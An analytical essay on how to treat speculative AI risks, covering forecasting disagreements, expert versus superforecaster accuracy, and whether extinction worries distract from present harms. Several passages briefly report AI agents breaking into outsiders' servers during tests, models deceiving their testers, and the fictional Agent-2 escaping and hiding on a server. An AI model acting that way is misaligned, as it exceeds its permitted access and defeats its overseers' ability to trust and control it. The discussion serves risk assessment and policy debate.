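Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were at or below 16 percent and a quarter were at or above 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with complete foreknowledge would give both nuclear war and AI catastrophe a probability of either zero or 100 percent.

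The remark about the god would rule out all stochastic uncertainty, because such a being would also know how every coin will land. The divergence among forecasters doesn't make nuclear war speculative in the defined sense. That would require that the risk might be zero, and nobody doubts that the weapons exist. The objection is stronger against the argument about grounding. Governments plan for nuclear war using estimates that differ by a factor of ten, so they can't dismiss AI catastrophe just because the estimates are subjective. They would need to explain why they accept a tenfold difference but not a hundredfold or larger one. Both sides describe the difference as one of degree.

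The AI Futures Project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their tests for speculative risk inconsistently. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about systemic harms, including entrenched discrimination, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of social trust, and say these matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replies that nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen social trust, and nobody has a precise model of the process. The loss of trust is therefore speculative by the same tests that count against misalignment, and any probability assigned to it has no basis.

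This objection largely succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some precedent exists, since earlier technologies, above all those of the Industrial Revolution, caused similar upheavals, and that several items on the list are already visible. But they reject such loose precedent from people who compare AI with past extinctions. If the erosion of trust deserves attention without a grounded probability, then the lack of one can't by itself disqualify misalignment.

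The last objection is an analogy with the early days of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" distrusted the extrapolation because most of the world does not change very quickly most of the time. The AI Futures Project recalls that people dismissed the danger because it still depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well outside China. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of making the same mistake by treating great uncertainty about a danger as certainty of safety.

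One pandemic proves little about AI, and the group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour early-warning systems, incident reporting and other measures that would help whichever view of AI is right, and they want policymakers to be readier to change course. The accusation applies better to someone who uses the word "speculative" to remove an item from an agenda permanently.

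Waiting to know more is good advice only when the knowledge will arrive early enough to use. Astronomers had about seven years between the 2 percent estimate and the asteroid's possible impact, so they could measure first and act later. In March 2020, the harm was already happening as the measurements came in.

### From "if" to "then we must"

Philosophers of technology had a similar argument twenty years ago about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) criticised reasoning that starts with a technology that might come about, drops the "if" along the way, and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. For example, if we could ever cure ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder, but it does not follow that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder.

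Nordmann found that speculative claims often relied on extrapolated trends. One workshop on brain-computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could transmit 40 bits a minute, up from two bits in 2002, and that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nobody at the workshop claimed that the trend would continue, but readers who were used to exponential growth in computing would hardly notice that the forecast was conditional.

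A hospital trustee might read about Agent-2, an AI model in *AI 2027*, and immediately ask which wards should close first when it reaches the hospital. The trustee would be assuming that such a model will exist and that it will escape.

Nordmann proposed examining the "if" more closely. He contrasted enhancement with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, and no one was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. He also thought that ethical concern was scarce and that speculation wasted it.

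One of his targets was Nick Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, and that it was therefore important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously. His logic still seems right, but his judgement about AI has become hard to defend, since the surveyed AI researchers' median forecast of 2047 falls before 2050. Nordmann treated human-level AI as one of the "incredible" futures, and the futures people find credible can change well within a career.

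The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. If ethicists had to avoid unlikely scenarios, she argued, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She thought they should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, and she noted that under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it is bad enough. Her reply works against anyone who would exclude a topic merely because it is improbable. But it relies on multiplying a harm by its probability, and no one can supply that probability for extinction.

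Armin Grunwald held that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that the people doing it make clear what kind of knowledge they have. He called the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. Similarly, according to an opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School, the more an inquiry has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical it should stay. However, a recommendation inherits the guesswork only if it depends on the guessed features, such as how Agent-2 would hide on a server. Practising with paper charts doesn't depend on them. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes a different case for speculation about computing, that it lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unvoiced.

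### Three AI risks

The table applies both tests, with the asteroid and nuclear war for comparison. The classification of the AI cases is open to dispute.

| Claim | Might the true risk be zero? | Is there a reference class or a model? |
|---|---|---|
| YR4 hits the Earth (as of early 2025) | Yes | Yes, a good physical model |
| Nuclear war within a decade | No | Weak: one nuclear conflict in some 80 years |
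| AI agents enter outsiders' systems | No, it has happened | A handful of cases |
| AI destroys many jobs in particular occupations | No, it has happened | Yes, earlier automation |
| AI destroys jobs across the whole economy at once | Yes | Disputed |
| AI causes human extinction | Yes | None that both sides accept |

When Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, an AI agent that hacked into other organisations' servers on its own was part of a fictional scenario. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed real intrusions of this kind in July 2026, so the risk can't be zero. The remaining uncertainty is mostly the kind an insurer faces, about how often intrusions will happen and how much they will cost. The incidents don't establish that agents would break in to escape human control permanently, and that claim is still speculative. They do somewhat weaken the argument that misbehaving systems will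 fail early tests and be redesigned, because the intrusions happened during tests and still affected outsiders.

A broad risk such as mass job loss can be speculative in some parts and not in others. Narayanan and Kapoor report that copywriters and translators have already seen substantial losses, so that part is not speculative. They consider the sudden automation of a large part of the economy implausible, because companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology and people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. If they are right, the risk of a sudden economy-wide collapse in employment may be close to zero, but not if AI can soon do the new tasks as well. Research could settle much of this, but estimating the risk from past technologies requires assuming that AI resembles them, which is the point in dispute.

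Extinction fits the definition best, but it is the risk least like the asteroid, because the one observation that would settle the matter beyond doubt would come too late to use, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Researchers can still separately check parts of the argument for the risk: whether models deceive their testers, whether they can copy themselves to other machines and keep running, and how much AI research they can do unaided. Models already deceive their testers to some degree. Bad results on all three would not show that extinction is likely, but they would make it much harder to maintain that the risk might be zero.

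### Changing the label

A risk can stop being speculative, as AI intrusions did within about a year of a widely read story about them. A hospital or government that gives speculative risks less attention needs to decide in advance what would make it reconsider. Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to be better prepared to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. A board needs specific triggers to put that advice into practice. It could write down the assumption it is relying on, the observation that would overturn that assumption, and the person responsible for noticing it.

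The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to install and test separate backups, and serious attacks are likely to follow about six months after the first clear evidence that AI agents can carry them out. If the board waits for that evidence, the backups will be ready about six months too late. It would have to act on an earlier, weaker sign and accept that some of these signs will be false alarms. The board can wait for clear evidence if a precaution takes only a week.

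AI companies may learn that a danger is real before anyone else does, and if they keep the finding to themselves, the risk will still look speculative to outsiders. The two camps agree on this, and the AI Futures Project lists transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies it shares with Narayanan and Kapoor.

A workable rule for the board in the example might be to keep the two pages off the agenda until a developer or a national cybersecurity agency reports that an AI agent has disrupted a service like the hospital's, or until the hospital's insurer asks about the risk. The rule should also let the board drop the item, as the astronomers did with YR4, if two years of testing showed that agents could no longer get out of a properly configured network.

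## Who can forecast transformative AI

The hospital board's rule leaves it to developers, security agencies and insurers to notice that AI has become more dangerous. That makes sense only if specialists predict such changes better than other people do. Estimating the chance that an AI-run attack will disable the hospital's computers takes more than one kind of specialist. Someone has to know what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Someone should also be good at forecasting, a separate skill that involves checking how often similar things have happened and revising an estimate by the right amount when news arrives. And someone has to know the hospital, including whether its backups are on the same network as everything else. One person rarely has all this expertise. A professor of machine learning may never have made a forecast that anyone scored, and the hospital's IT manager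 may not know how developers train their models.

Much of the evidence on how AI knowledge compares with forecasting skill comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its current project, LEAP. Every month the institute asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers about the future of AI. It also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier research, so they may be better at forecasting than the average American.

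### Benchmarks over the next few years

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked all three groups how long a task AI would, by the end of the year, be able to complete 80 percent of the time. The measure comes from METR, which gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its *80 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Length here means the time a person needs, so a model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes. The horizon applies only to software work like METR's, so it doesn't mean that AI can do any three-hour job in a hospital.

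The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That put the record above the public's median and within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

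| Question, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80 percent horizon by end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches eight hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years (share agreeing) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people worse at forming relationships (share agreeing) | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

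The groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026 but were nine years apart on when the horizon would reach eight hours. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings. Even at one doubling a year, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts' forecast of 2030 implies that each doubling would take about three years, although the record had just doubled in a single step. Many panelists answered before the Mythos result, and progress could slow, but the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 looks easier to defend.

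The experts had also been too cautious a few months earlier. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, more than four years ahead of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, about three more than the experts expected for 2026, which makes the error seem smaller.

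The 2022 tournament gives a longer record. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent.

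The experts' knowledge of AI may explain why they forecast its progress better than the superforecasters, but some of their success may have been optimism that turned out to be right. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and they were right to do so only in AI. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts were further off.

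Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A sample of the educated public did far worse, typically scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Yet in 2026 the public's median forecast for METR's horizon was only 24 minutes below the experts'. The comparisons differ because the tournament scores are for individuals, while many people's errors cancel out in a median. When the institute scored the median forecasts of the tournament's participants, accuracy improved by about one standard deviation.

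Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, even the participants' median forecast did not beat the trend algorithm.

Forecasts of AI progress aren't always too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025, run by the website AI Digest, was about right on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey's questions tracked the ideas behind *AI 2027*, so it probably attracted people who already expected rapid progress.

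The premise about specialists is only partly right for benchmarks a few years ahead. Specialists forecast these much better than an average member of the public, but only about as well as superforecasters, and a board could often match both by extending the trend in past results. This method fails when progress jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved suddenly once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

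### AI systems as forecasters

Even if skilled forecasters are scarce, a hospital may soon be able to get skilled forecasts from software. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which language models and people forecast the same real events. In its October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, the institute recalled that the statistician Nate Silver had said AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two.

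By spring 2026, the gap in accuracy between the best AI and human superforecasters was small. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) compares their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives 80 percent to something that happens scores 0.04. On questions drawn from prediction markets, the superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI about 0.059, which is roughly the difference between always missing by 20 percentage points and always missing by 24. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its point about early claims of parity is reasonable. In March, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters' median on a preliminary leaderboard,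 but by April, after more questions had resolved, only one still was.

Some papers claim that AI has caught up with human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, discounts their results because they test models on events that have already happened, so information about the outcome can leak into the test. It finds that professional forecasters still outperform individual bots in live tournaments. However, a commenter on the October update objected that ForecastBench compares one model with the median of many superforecasters, which seems unfair given how much taking a median improves accuracy. Developers have also released stronger models since the spring.

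Even if language models matched superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, that would tell a board little about the long run. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10 percent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from zero to 100 percent. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and asking more models would add almost nothing, because they learned from overlapping text that probably included the researchers' published estimates.

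### Dates decades away

Nobody has shown that the people who were right about 2025 can also be trusted about 2050. When the institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero.

The algorithm that assumed no change did well over three years because most things changed slowly. The same assumption would have ruled out the industrial revolution in 1750, and it rules out transformative AI today. Short-run accuracy therefore does not establish long-run accuracy, for an algorithm or for a person.

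Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to extinction risks, because results arrive slowly and short-run events that can stand in for long-run ones are hard to find. Four months of discussion moved neither experts nor superforecasters much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest this was because people look for evidence that confirms their view when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Sceptics are also unlikely to be embarrassed soon, since their long-run forecasts take just as long to test.

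The best-known dates come from surveys, led by Katja Grace for the research group AI Impacts, of when AI researchers expect "high-level machine intelligence" to exist. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the year by which the researchers thought there was a 50% chance of such machines existing. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It was 2042 in the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. This replaces the 2047 date that Sarma and colleagues, among others, still used.

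The largest revision came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and presumably surprised many AI researchers. A good forecaster's date should be as likely to move later as earlier, since anyone who expects to revise it in a particular direction should do so now. The researchers' dates moved earlier three times in a row, which suggests that their early forecasts were too cautious. Over a longer period, forecasts have moved in both directions. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which a different sample of experts put the even-odds date between 2040 and 2050, close to the latest answer.

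In the 2023 survey, researchers expected the full automation of labour 69 years after machines could do every task. In the latest round the gap was still 56 years. The researchers' date for automating every occupation was 2098, and the survey team doesn't know why it is so much later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see what AI would still be unable to do for half a century. The researchers evidently didn't base both answers on one settled view.

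The respondents also don't represent all specialists. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got a response from about 10 percent and analysed 1,580 sets of answers. It invited people who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal, which takes no skill at forecasting. AI Impacts warns that even experts' accuracy is uncertain on an unprecedented risk. It also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. That could matter a good deal, because *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers can see results that others can't, but they have also chosen to work there and often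 have money at stake. An outsider can't tell how much of their confidence comes from those results and how much from their commitment to the work or their financial interest.

LEAP's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents for a target that is easier in most respects. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and allowed it to cost up to five times as much as human labour. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. AI Impacts' respondents had given 2042 for machines that can also do physical work and cost less than people.

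LEAP's dates are easy to misquote because panelists gave them on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80 percent likely. A forecaster who gave the median expert's answers would see a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 on that assumption but only a 40 percent chance overall, and would reach even odds some time between 2050 and 2065. A hospital trustee could notice that a quoted date leaves out the assumption without knowing anything about machine learning.

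Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026 and found no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check any method. They also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They take some reassurance from the fact that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But the respondents, bettors and modellers all saw ChatGPT and read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test the influential models, and want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

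No group has yet earned the right to have its long-run dates believed over another's.

### Deferring to the AI community

Politicians have often treated the AI community as if it had earned that trust. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and many other prominent researchers. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object that he presented a deeply divided community as if it had one view. They argue that long-run predictions about AI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology changes history.

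The participants fall into two camps, "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics". They disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress accelerates or levels off. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't directly settle any of these questions. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed".

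Their best example is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Extending a trend had beaten most individual forecasters over three years in the tournament, but to do it over 120 years Adams had to assume that the trend would never level off and that coal and thought obey the same law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that a succession of new ones keeps overall progress exponential. Historians are at least as well placed as engineers to judge that claim, because it is about the history of technology.

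Fisher and Severini therefore want a wider idea of expertise, and Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in historians, econometricians and cognitive scientists. Their argument is a convincing case against deferring to AI researchers alone on whether AI will transform society. It doesn't show that historians would forecast better, and nobody has scored their forecasts. Technical knowledge also matters more on narrower questions, such as whether a model can already copy itself to another server. The commentator Hanania suggests in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a layperson can usually trust experts when they agree. But in the latest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk of extinction or something similar at 1 percent or less, and another quarter at 25 percent or more.

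### What AI will do to everyone else

There is even less evidence about how well people forecast social effects. In the AI Digest survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, but too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much AI would be on the public's mind. One year's results are limited evidence, but they suggest that people who can predict a model's test scores may not be able to predict how customers and voters respond to it. Experts and superforecasters also struggle to agree on what test scores imply about social effects. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI sped up AI research. METR ran the study because people who accept the same measurements still disagree about their consequences.

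LEAP does include some social questions that can eventually be scored, though its forecasts on them have no track record yet. Experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10 percent. People with a year's experience or less made up about 7 percent of new hires at 15 large technology companies in late 2025, down from 15 percent in 2023. The median expert expects that share to be 7.8 percent in 2040, and the superforecasters expect 10 percent.

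Other LEAP questions will never have a clear answer. Experts are more likely than the public to think that AI will be good for the United States, perhaps because they know something the public doesn't, or because they expect to be among those who benefit. Knowing about AI gives nobody special authority on what counts as good. Experts and the public gave almost the same answer on whether AI will make people worse at forming relationships, while the superforecasters' answer differed from both.

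Ambiguous questions can distort the results further. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The experts' average answer was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a forum post, points out that the expected share of panelists choosing an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome. A forecaster who was certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid progress" would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

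For effects on a particular organisation, local knowledge can matter more than either AI expertise or forecasting skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80 percent chance that AI agents will be able to run a crippling cyberattack within five years. If they can, there is a 25 percent chance that someone aims one at the hospital, and a 25 percent chance that such an attack gets through. The product is the 5 percent used earlier for the break-even rule. An AI researcher who proved that the capability would arrive within five years would raise it to 6.25 percent. An IT manager who discovered that the backups shared a network with everything else might double the estimated chance of an attack getting through, which would raise the total to 10 percent. Once the board counted the cost of new backup systems, the half-day exercise had a break-even probability of 7 percent, so only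 the IT manager's discovery would change the decision.

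## Whether distant risks take attention from present ones

If the board asks the hospital's IT manager to spend the month preparing a briefing on *AI 2027*, she may not have time to check the backups and discover that they share a network with everything else. Many critics of talk about superintelligence fear the same kind of loss on a larger scale. They argue that distant dangers take attention away from present ones, which people in the debate call *crowding out* or distraction.

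"Attention" means different things for a person, an organisation and a society. A person's attention to a risk is how much they think and worry about it, which researchers mostly measure by asking them. An organisation attends to a risk when its managers and committees spend time on it. A society's attention consists of the money, research and laws it devotes to the risk. One kind of attention can exist without the others. For example, a voter can worry about AI for years without her parliament passing any law on it, and a board can spend an hour on a subject that worries none of its members.

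The economist Herbert Simon explained in 1971 why attention is scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints the passage, in which Simon's neighbours buy a pair of rabbits that multiply until lettuce runs short. Information uses up attention as rabbits eat lettuce, and most of its cost falls on the recipient. The two pages of *AI 2027* cost the hospital almost nothing to print. But if 12 trustees each read them for ten minutes and then discuss them for 15, this takes five hours of trustees' time, which belongs in the cost term of the break-even rule.

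Simon also argued that a new unit relieves a manager of information only if it takes in more than it sends out. A health ministry meets this condition if it reads 50 forecasts and sends hospitals one page of instructions, but not if it forwards the forecasts.

Attention is limited, but that alone doesn't show that AI scenarios displace work on present AI harms. If a hospital board discusses a scenario for 15 minutes, the time might come from its discussion of the discharge-letter software or from an unrelated item, such as the car park.

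### The charge

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that distant risks take attention from present ones. He accepted that policymakers could in theory deal with both, but thought that limited attention, money and political capital often force them to choose. His main example was the voluntary commitments the White House had just negotiated with AI developers. These applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence, so they largely did not cover the products the companies were already selling, while many of the same companies were laying off their "responsible AI" teams. He also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress to license future systems but dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

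O'Shaughnessy also worried that if governments treat superintelligence as a matter of national security, they will discuss it in places such as the G7 and the American National Security Council, where the civil society groups that know most about AI's effects on civil rights have no seat.

Others made the same charge. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords thought the apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe, and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

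Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the argument as a chain of premises. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. These effects then distract everyone from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They concede that some distraction is possible. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.)

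Their point about ChatGPT is a good reply to the claim that fear of extinction caused the boom. It is weaker against O'Shaughnessy's examples, where it hardly matters who started the conversation. A company can talk about future models to avoid discussing present ones, even if voters care about privacy as much as before. To show that this did harm, O'Shaughnessy would need to show that the White House could otherwise have got commitments about existing products, and he doesn't.

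### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind* reports that she attributed a dip in public concern about climate change in 2001 to the September 11 attacks. Grist's *Google searches for global warming go down when unemployment rises* (2010) gave further evidence from California, where residents became less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue when their county's unemployment rose.

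The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test because it arrived so suddenly. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, respondents thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They were also very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. But the share of British Twitter posts containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

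Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that attention may be finite, but found only limited evidence that worry is. Both studies are more credible because Weber co-wrote this one and Lorraine Whitmarsh, who had earlier reported that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change, co-wrote the British one.

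Worry about one threat might spread to others, an idea psychologists call *affect generalization*. The evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites some studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and others in which it fell during armed conflicts.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure concern. A person who names unemployment as the most important issue can't also name the environment, even if she worries about it as much as ever. Shares of tweets involve the same trade-off, because they must add up to 100 percent. But someone who rates each threat separately can give them all the top mark. As expected, the evidence for displacement comes largely from measures that force a choice, while separate ratings mostly hold steady.

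### The Zurich experiments

The best direct test with AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

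Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

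All participants then rated a series of possible outcomes. In February they judged how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

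The table shows the effects of reading the existential headlines. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in average | Adjusted P |
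|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
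| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower any rating of present harms, and most of those ratings rose slightly. Participants in June considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis. The adjusted P of 0.051 is too close to the threshold to dismiss the result. But the larger June experiment did not repeat it, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The gap between the May and June results is also bigger than chance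 would usually produce. It might matter that half of the May participants were British and none of the June ones were, or that each person in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas everyone in June rated them all.

Participants also rated the impact of existential and present risks about equally. That is odd if they had the end of humanity in mind, so some of them may have taken the existential statements less literally than the researchers did.

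The exposure was also small. Reading five headlines raised the capability rating by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and a warning that barely changes people's views on catastrophe can't be expected to displace many other concerns. Longer exposure can change views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent, and 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who attend such an event are not typical, and the figures concern catastrophe, not bias or job losses, so they don't show how such events affect concern about present harms.

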